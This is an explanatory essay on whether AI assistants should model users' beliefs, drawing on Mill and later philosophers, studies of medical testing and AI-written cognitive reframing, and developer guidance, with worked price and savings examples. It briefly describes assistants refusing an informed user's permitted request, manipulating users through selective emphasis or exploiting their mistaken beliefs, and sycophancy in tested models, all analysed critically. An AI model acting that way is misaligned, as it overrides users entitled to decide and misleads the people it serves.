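An assistant doesn't need to know what a user believes if it would give the same advice anyway, as when the supplement costs only $5. At other prices, knowing the belief can improve the advice. Suppose A and B are equally common among the assistant's users, and the assistant knows the true chance but can't tell which of them it is talking to. If it learns what the user believes, it can work out from past purchases how much avoiding the illness is worth to them. The table shows the average monthly gain from the best advice in each case.

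| Price of the supplement | Gain without knowing the belief | Gain when the belief is known | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $15 | $5 |
| $30 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $40 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both users should buy if the price is below $10, and neither should if it is above $50, so at those prices the belief doesn't change the advice. Even at $30, where the belief matters most, the assistant shouldn't ask about it if answering would be more than $10 worth of trouble for the user.

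This calculation assumes that users follow the advice. A man with diabetes may be right to take his tablets whatever he believes, but he won't necessarily take them. An AI can more easily do without a belief model when it can carry out the task itself, such as choosing a delivery route, than when it has to persuade someone to act.

An assistant can also take people's choices at face value if their information about the relevant facts is as good as its own. This is likely when they have made the same choice many times and quickly seen the result, as a commuter has on a familiar road. It is less likely when someone chooses a pension, since they may do so only once and won't know for decades how well they chose.

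When users start out ignorant, feedback on real outcomes can replace a belief model, provided the outcome comes soon and people can tell what caused it. These conditions hold for a television or a film recommendation, but not for a supplement or a pension. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake and will believe a correction, the designer can simply publish one.

None of these reasons requires a currency converter to model its user's beliefs. The case for doing without such a model is much weaker for an AI health coach that talks to the same woman every day for a year, because the results of its advice may take years to appear and she will probably follow the advice only if she believes it.

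## Is it paternalistic to act on a model of someone's beliefs?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and a passer-by who knows about the danger but has no time to warn him. Mill thought the passer-by could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

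To act on this reasoning, the passer-by has to assume that the man thinks the bridge is safe. An AI health coach that tracks a woman's beliefs makes similar assumptions every day, and some may lead it to work against what she asked for. This could be *paternalism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that they will be better off. On this definition, the interference has to limit someone's liberty or autonomy, so a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't count. An assistant that only told A that the supplement works one time in ten wouldn't be paternalistic either, though some philosophers use the word more widely.

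### Correcting a fact and overriding an aim

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two views of when interference is justified. As Begon explains in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, *soft paternalism* allows us to protect people from the harm their involuntary choices would cause them, including choices they make in ignorance of the facts. It doesn't allow us to interfere with an adult's voluntary choice, whatever the consequences. *Hard paternalism* sometimes allows us to interfere with voluntary choices too.

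Suppose the man on the bridge speaks only Japanese and the passer-by can't explain the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a soft paternalist would hold the man back only to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the passer-by has to let go, though a hard paternalist might keep hold of him. The encyclopedia also describes a man about to jump out of a window. He is wrong about a fact if he thinks he will float gently to the ground, but if he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, we may disagree with his values without being able to point to a factual mistake.

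All three of the men in this table would step onto the bridge in the same way.

| What the man believes | What he wants | What it means to keep him off the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | To get across safely | Protecting him from a risk he doesn't know about |
| The bridge may collapse | To reach his child on the far side | Overriding his decision to take a risk |
| The bridge will collapse | To die | Overriding his decision to end his life |

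Whether the passer-by is correcting a mistake or overriding an aim depends on which row is true, and the passer-by has to rely on a belief model to tell which. The difficulty of inferring beliefs from choices is therefore a moral problem as well as a technical one. An assistant with the wrong model may override someone's considered decision while its designers think it is clearing up a misunderstanding.

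Designers could also abuse the distinction by modelling the user as so ignorant that almost any interference looks soft. Begon similarly warns that people who mistrust a group may too readily assume that its members' choices are involuntary. One safeguard is to tell the user the fact she seems not to know and see whether she changes her mind. If she believes it and still wants the same thing, ignorance wasn't the reason for her choice.

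Mill's own rule is stricter than the bridge example suggests, because he allows force only when the harm is certain. When there is only a danger, others should warn the man and then leave him alone, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Most of what an assistant knows about a user's health or money concerns possible rather than certain harm, so by this rule it should usually only warn the user.

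The rule is hardest to apply to people who are partly informed. Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, and the philosopher Richard Arneson objects that soft paternalism then makes a great deal depend on whether a choice is just voluntary enough or falls slightly short. Arneson also points out that some people value being impetuous. A woman who dislikes weighing every decision might not want an assistant to make her wait until she understands all the risks.

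### A negative judgement of someone's competence

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because of the judgement behind it. By his definition, which Begon quotes, paternalism is trying to improve someone's life because you doubt their ability to manage it well themselves. A man who refuses to lend a friend £50 for fear that she will spend it on heroin is being paternalistic, even though he takes nothing from her and forces her to do nothing. He treats her as if she couldn't rationally pursue her own good, and so denies her the status of a free and equal citizen.

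On Quong's definition, an act is paternalistic only if it rests on a doubt about how well someone would decide *if she had the relevant information*. Someone who lacks a fact through no fault of her own may be perfectly competent, so supplying the fact implies nothing bad about her. In a belief model, the entry "Hasn't heard that diabetes damages organs before it causes symptoms" records a gap in a patient's information, while "Overestimates her own willpower" records a doubt about a gym member's competence. An assistant that steered the gym member away from the flat fee because of the second entry would be paternalistic in Quong's sense, even if her attendance record showed that the entry was true.

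Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that equal status doesn't require equal ability. Nobody thinks people must be equally good at choosing pensions to deserve equal moral consideration. Saying that someone makes mistakes also doesn't imply that she can't reason, since everybody makes them. Turner does see a real danger that others may think less of a person when they see her receiving this kind of help. That would damage her *social* status, which does depend on what people think of her.

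David Enoch accepts that paternalism can be disrespectful but thinks the disrespect lies in the action. If good evidence shows that someone will decide badly, we do her no wrong by believing it, but her autonomy gives us a reason not to let that belief influence how we treat her. An assistant that followed this view could predict that a woman would miss most of her gym sessions, but couldn't use the prediction as grounds for overruling her.

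Daniel Groll argues that a competent patient's decision is supposed to settle the matter, rather than be weighed against other considerations. She could therefore resent a doctor who merely weighed her wishes against the expected benefit, even if the doctor ended up respecting them. An assistant would reason the same way if it scored each action by how much it benefits the user and subtracted 1,000 points if she had said no. It would nearly always do as she says, but it would overrule her whenever it expected a benefit above 1,000. By Groll's reasoning, the assistant should instead treat her refusal as a limit on what it may do, however large the benefit looks. Groll allows weighing for patients who aren't competent to decide, so somebody still has to judge who is competent.

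### Can offering reasons be an insult?

An assistant that avoids force and trickery and only gives people reasons may still be paternalistic. George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust in her capacity to recognise or weigh them for herself. It can insult her and intrude on a decision she wanted to work out alone. Begon adds that, on Tsai's view, the reasons may come before she has had a chance to deliberate, and so replace her own thinking.

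The paternalism objection is relevant to belief models because they let an assistant argue against beliefs the user hasn't yet expressed. Suppose a woman mentions that she might change careers. Her assistant infers that she is too optimistic about the new field and immediately sends her six replies to arguments she hasn't made. The replies may all be sound, but she might reasonably feel that the assistant was making the decision for her.

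Other philosophers dispute what is wrong with such persuasion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that some rational persuasion is objectionable, but because it goes against the person's will. On that view, the six replies would be fine if the woman had asked for them. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own understanding. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats trying to change someone's mind on a moral question as an essential way of recognising that she can reason. If something similar holds for practical questions, an assistant that kept quiet because it thought the woman couldn't cope with an argument would also be slighting her.

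These positions are closer in practice than they look. An assistant can say that it knows something relevant and let her decide whether to hear it now. If she does want the information, getting it takes her little effort. This approach doesn't suit emergencies, but career changes are rarely that urgent.

### Advice for everyone, or advice for her

An AI system that models a user's beliefs can tailor its help to that person, and philosophers disagree about whether such tailoring makes paternalism better or worse. Quong thinks paternalism is easier to justify between individuals than by the state, because an individual can take account of the other person's situation, whereas a general law treats careful people as if they were careless.

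Turner thinks that help based on close knowledge of someone can be more objectionable than help based on a generalisation about people. If a stranger posted you a free ticket to a nature park, with a letter explaining that people in general don't appreciate nature and that she was sending tickets to random houses, you would probably find this odd but harmless. If the letter instead said that she knew you, had noticed that *you* fail to appreciate nature, and would like you to think again, Turner would find it far more objectionable, even if she had learned about you without prying. The second letter forces you to face another person's opinion of you, and you may feel exposed whether or not that opinion is correct. Turner thinks this kind of help belongs in a personal relationship of trust.

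This may not apply to software. Part of the discomfort comes from knowing that another person has judged you, and some people may find it easier to accept "you seem to think diet won't help" from a program than from a neighbour. Others may mind more, because a company runs the program and may keep a record of the judgement. Research on whether users resent an assistant's inferences about their beliefs would help to settle the question.

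Even so, Turner's example gives designers another reason to correct a common mistake for everyone at once, because then nobody feels singled out. Mill approved of a similar measure for poisons, labelling the bottle. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because it would be expensive for all of them and would sometimes stop people with a legitimate use.

### Wronging someone by what one believes about her

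So far the complaint has been about acting on a belief model, but some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone before anyone acts on it. In an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a man with a drinking problem has stayed sober for months. At a reception, a colleague spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his partner smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. He feels hurt by what she believes, and may think she owes him an apology even if she never mentions it.

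Enoch and Spectre set out Basu and Schroeder's explanation in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. Because so much is at stake for the couple, the partner needs stronger evidence than she would to believe, say, that he was biting his nails again. Their relationship also gives her a moral reason not to form the belief. Basu and Schroeder hold that this reason counts against the belief in the same way that missing evidence would, so a belief that wrongs someone is always unjustified.

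Enoch and Spectre reply with a case that matters for any system that stores probabilities. Suppose a man smells of wine, and his partner's estimate of the chance that he is drinking rises from 0.1 to 0.8, though she doesn't conclude that he is. He would probably be just as hurt as if she had. Yet she has only responded to evidence, and it is hard to see how morality could require her to ignore the smell. They conclude that beliefs never wrong people in themselves, but that related conduct can, such as failing to listen to his explanation or walking out on him.

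*Belief, blame, and inquiry* defends the opposite conclusion by distinguishing beliefs from degrees of confidence. Forming a belief ends an inquiry, but adjusting a probability doesn't. Someone who makes up her mind too soon can wrong another person by becoming unwilling to inquire further, while someone who is only 80% confident hasn't wronged anyone in this way.

A program probably doesn't have beliefs of the kind that could wrong someone, but the two sides in this dispute would give its designers much the same advice. An assistant that writes "is drinking again" in a user's permanent profile will treat the matter as settled in every later conversation. One that records a probability of 0.8, along with the evidence for it, can still ask him and lower the figure when he mentions the spilled wine. This gives him a chance to correct the record before the assistant acts on it. Enoch and Spectre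 would call this a duty to gather evidence, and a defender of Basu and Schroeder could call it a way of avoiding a wrongful belief.

### People who would rather not know

Mill supported warning labels because the buyer of a poison "cannot wish not to know" what it is. He was probably right about poison, but some people do wish not to know things about themselves. Anyone with a parent who has Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a one in two chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show for certain whether they have inherited it, but few take the test before symptoms appear.

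Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease. Those who hadn't been tested were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it decided quite differently. The researchers suggest that untested people benefit enough from their hopeful beliefs to make up for the worse decisions those beliefs lead to. Here, beliefs affect utilities as well as probabilities. If knowing the result would add 10 units to a woman's well-being by improving her plans, but losing hope would take away 15, she has good reason to avoid the test.

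The explanation is inferred from behaviour, which makes it hard to tell beliefs and preferences apart. A man who works until 65 may be hopeful, or he may want to keep working whatever the test result. Still, the study shows why an assistant shouldn't treat every gap between a user's probabilities and the true ones as an error to correct.

Asking whether the person wants to know works for the genetic test, because people at risk already know there is something to find out. But suppose an assistant notices that a woman's typing has become clumsy in a way that suggests early Huntington's disease. If it asks, "Would you like to know what I have noticed about your health?", the question reveals much of the answer. The assistant would need to have asked her long before, in general terms, what health information she would want it to volunteer. Her answer might still change, since someone who didn't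 want to know at 25 may want to know before having children.

The assistant can respect her wish without deceiving her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who falsely tells a patient that he doesn't have a fatal disease, to keep him from becoming depressed. Such a lie is wrong unless something outweighs it, because it abuses the trust people place in assertions. The assistant can preserve the woman's hope by saying nothing about the typing. If she asks directly whether it has noticed any symptoms, silence will no longer protect her hope, and a reassuring answer would be a lie.

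### When an AI rewrites someone's story

Beliefs about oneself are harder to correct than beliefs about genes, because there is often no test for them. Therapists use *cognitive reframing* to help people see a setback more constructively. For example, "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline" might become "it was a setback, but it's an opportunity to learn". In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that automates this. In the summer of 2024, the study's 28 participants wrote about something stressful in their lives. GPT-4o then labelled some of their thoughts as distortions, challenged them, and rewrote each story in the first person. Participants saw only the rewritten story.

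| Measure | Scale | Average change after reading the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 |
| Fits the person I want to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 |
| Fits the person I am now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 |
| Feels like my own text | 1 to 5 | −1.93 |

Most participants felt less bad after reading the AI's version of their story, but it seemed less like theirs, which is partly to be expected since they hadn't written it. One changed the word "commit" in a sentence about embracing a unique identity, explaining that it sounded too certain to say out loud with confidence. Another missed the "jagged parts" that the AI had smoothed over. A man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected, and called it "empty talk". He had described his situation accurately,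 but the AI treated a real obstacle as if it were a gloomy way of looking at things.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in mood may have come from the passing of time or from writing about the problem. All but one of the participants were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. The results therefore don't show how well reframing works as treatment, but they do show that people can feel better while feeling that a machine has misdescribed them. An assistant that measured its success only by its users' mood would not detect that they felt misdescribed.

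The hidden steps are the most paternalistic part of the design. Between the two versions, the AI decided which of a person's thoughts were distorted, and the person couldn't see or dispute its list. A version that showed its reasoning could have asked the man with the visa problem whether he was really unable to travel. One participant said she would be more receptive to several options than to a single instruction.

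### Using a belief model against its subject

A record of what a woman believes can help an assistant explain something to her, but it could also help a company take advantage of her. Suppose a pension pays her $10,000 a year for life. Official tables suggest that she has about 20 years left, but she has told her assistant that she expects to live only 10. Ignoring interest, she thinks the pension is worth $100,000 when it is worth about $200,000. A firm that knew this could offer her $110,000 for it, and she would gladly accept without the firm having to lie to her.

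Persuasion can mislead even when every statement in it is true and relevant. Thomas Mitchell, an Oxford philosopher, argues that a communicator who chooses which audiences see which arguments is liable to mislead them, even when using only rational persuasion. A fund manager who knows what customers believe could show last year's returns to people who worry about inflation and the low fees to people who worry about costs, and mention the risk of loss only to people who have already thought of it. Each customer would hear a good argument chosen to fit the gaps in her knowledge. Gabriel and colleagues similarly warn that personalisation can make assistants more helpful but leave people more vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

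Mill thought people should be free to advise one another about anything they are free to do, but he had doubts when the adviser profits from the advice, as when someone makes a living by encouraging what is bad for others. The same doubt applies to an assistant whose owner earns a commission on pensions, however accurate its model of the customer.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers agree on little about what makes an influence manipulative, beyond the idea that it interferes with or exploits someone's decision-making in ways she wouldn't want. People's judgements about manipulation are unreliable too. In experiments the encyclopedia reports, Americans objected to a method of influence when it served the other side's political aims and approved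 of the same method when it served their own.

A more practical test is whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. If the firm had to tell the woman, "We are offering $110,000 because you underestimate how long you will live", she would refuse. Honest help usually still works when disclosed. The encyclopedia cites a study of decisions about end-of-life care in which a pre-selected option worked just as well after people learned why it was there. An assistant could show each user what it thinks she believes and how that affects its advice. This would let her correct mistakes and detect manipulation, though it would also confront her with its opinion of her, as Turner's letter-writer does.

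Researchers would have to compare the same AI with and without a record of each listener's beliefs to find out how much a belief model adds to the AI's power to persuade. This test wouldn't measure the danger in the pension example, because the firm profits from a mistake the woman has already made.

A belief model threatens privacy even if nobody uses it to persuade. A woman may not mind that her assistant records her supplement purchases, but object to it inferring that she expects to die young. She never disclosed that belief, so she can't easily keep it from an insurer or employer who obtains the record. Turner discusses Ian Carter's idea of *opacity respect*, which means declining to look beyond what people choose to show of themselves. Carter applies it mainly to how the state should treat citizens. For an assistant, it would be a reason to infer only the beliefs that a task requires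 and to delete them when the task is over. Doing so would limit the benefit of long-term tracking, the main reason belief models are useful to a health coach.

### What two developers tell their models

AI companies have had to take a position on these questions because users are often mistaken. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic asks the model to look beyond the literal request to the user's underlying goal. Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and respect their right to decide matters within their own purview. If a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis. In a version of the openness test, it treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone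 wrong.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec covers much of the same ground. It instructs models not to flatter users. When a request seems to conflict with a user's own long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. If a user shows signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

Both companies therefore come close to Mill's rule for uncertain dangers, which is to warn people and then let them choose. Anthropic asks its model to weigh well-being against autonomy and lean towards autonomy, while OpenAI describes something more like a procedure. In ordinary cases the two would often lead to the same reply. Both approaches require the model to tell when a request rests on a mistake, but it can often do this from the conversation, without keeping a profile of the user. The companies are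 describing what they want, and the tests of sycophancy show that models don't always behave as their developers intend.

### Moving the savings

Suppose a man tells his assistant to move $60,000 from a savings account into an investment fund. The account would grow to $61,800 in a year. The fund would grow to $66,000 in a good year and shrink to $42,000 in a bad one. He plans to buy a flat with the money next year. After a bad year he couldn't buy it, which he would mind as much as losing another $20,000. He thinks the chance of a bad year is 2%, but it is 15%.

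By his own figures, moving the money is worth 0.98 × $66,000 + 0.02 × $22,000 = $65,120, so the fund looks much better than the account. At the true probability, moving it is worth 0.85 × $66,000 + 0.15 × $22,000 = $59,400. He would be $2,400 better off leaving the money where it is.

Another customer gives the same instruction. She knows the chance of a bad year is 0.15, has no plans for the money, and wants the highest average return. For her, the fund is worth 0.85 × $66,000 + 0.15 × $42,000 = $62,400, which beats the account by $600. The assistant can't tell from the instruction which customer it is dealing with.

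| What the assistant does | Average result for the mistaken man | Average result for the informed woman |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the money without comment | −$2,400 | +$600 |
| States the risk, then does what the customer decides | $0 | +$600 |
| Asks what the customer expects, then corrects any mistake | $0 | +$600 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 |

(The figures compare each result with leaving the money in the account.)

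If the assistant complies without comment, it respects what the man said but not what he wants. If it refuses, it protects him but overrides the woman, who has made no mistake. Stating the risk serves both, and the assistant doesn't need to know what either believed. It might say, "In about one year in seven, this fund could lose 30%. Do you need the money soon?"

Asking what the customer expects takes longer and could feel like an exam, so it makes sense mainly when a plain statement might not be enough. Suppose he hears that the chance of a bad year is 0.15 but settles on 0.05. He will still move the money, because the account looks better to him only if he puts that chance above about 0.095. If the assistant asks why he is so confident, he might answer that the fund hasn't had a bad year since he first heard of it. The assistant can then show him a longer record. Here a model of his belief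 improves the explanation, and he can see what the assistant is doing and why.

If he has seen the longer record and still thinks the risk is 0.05, the assistant should move the money. He may be wrong, but he knows the evidence, and the loss is not certain. If the "fund" were a fraud, however, the assistant could reasonably hold the payment until it had warned him. He doesn't want to give his savings to a thief, just as the man on the bridge doesn't want to fall into the river.

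The assistant's figure may also be wrong. If the chance of a bad year is 0.02, as the man thought, a refusal would cost him $3,320 on average. An assistant that states its figure and source at least lets him look for the error.
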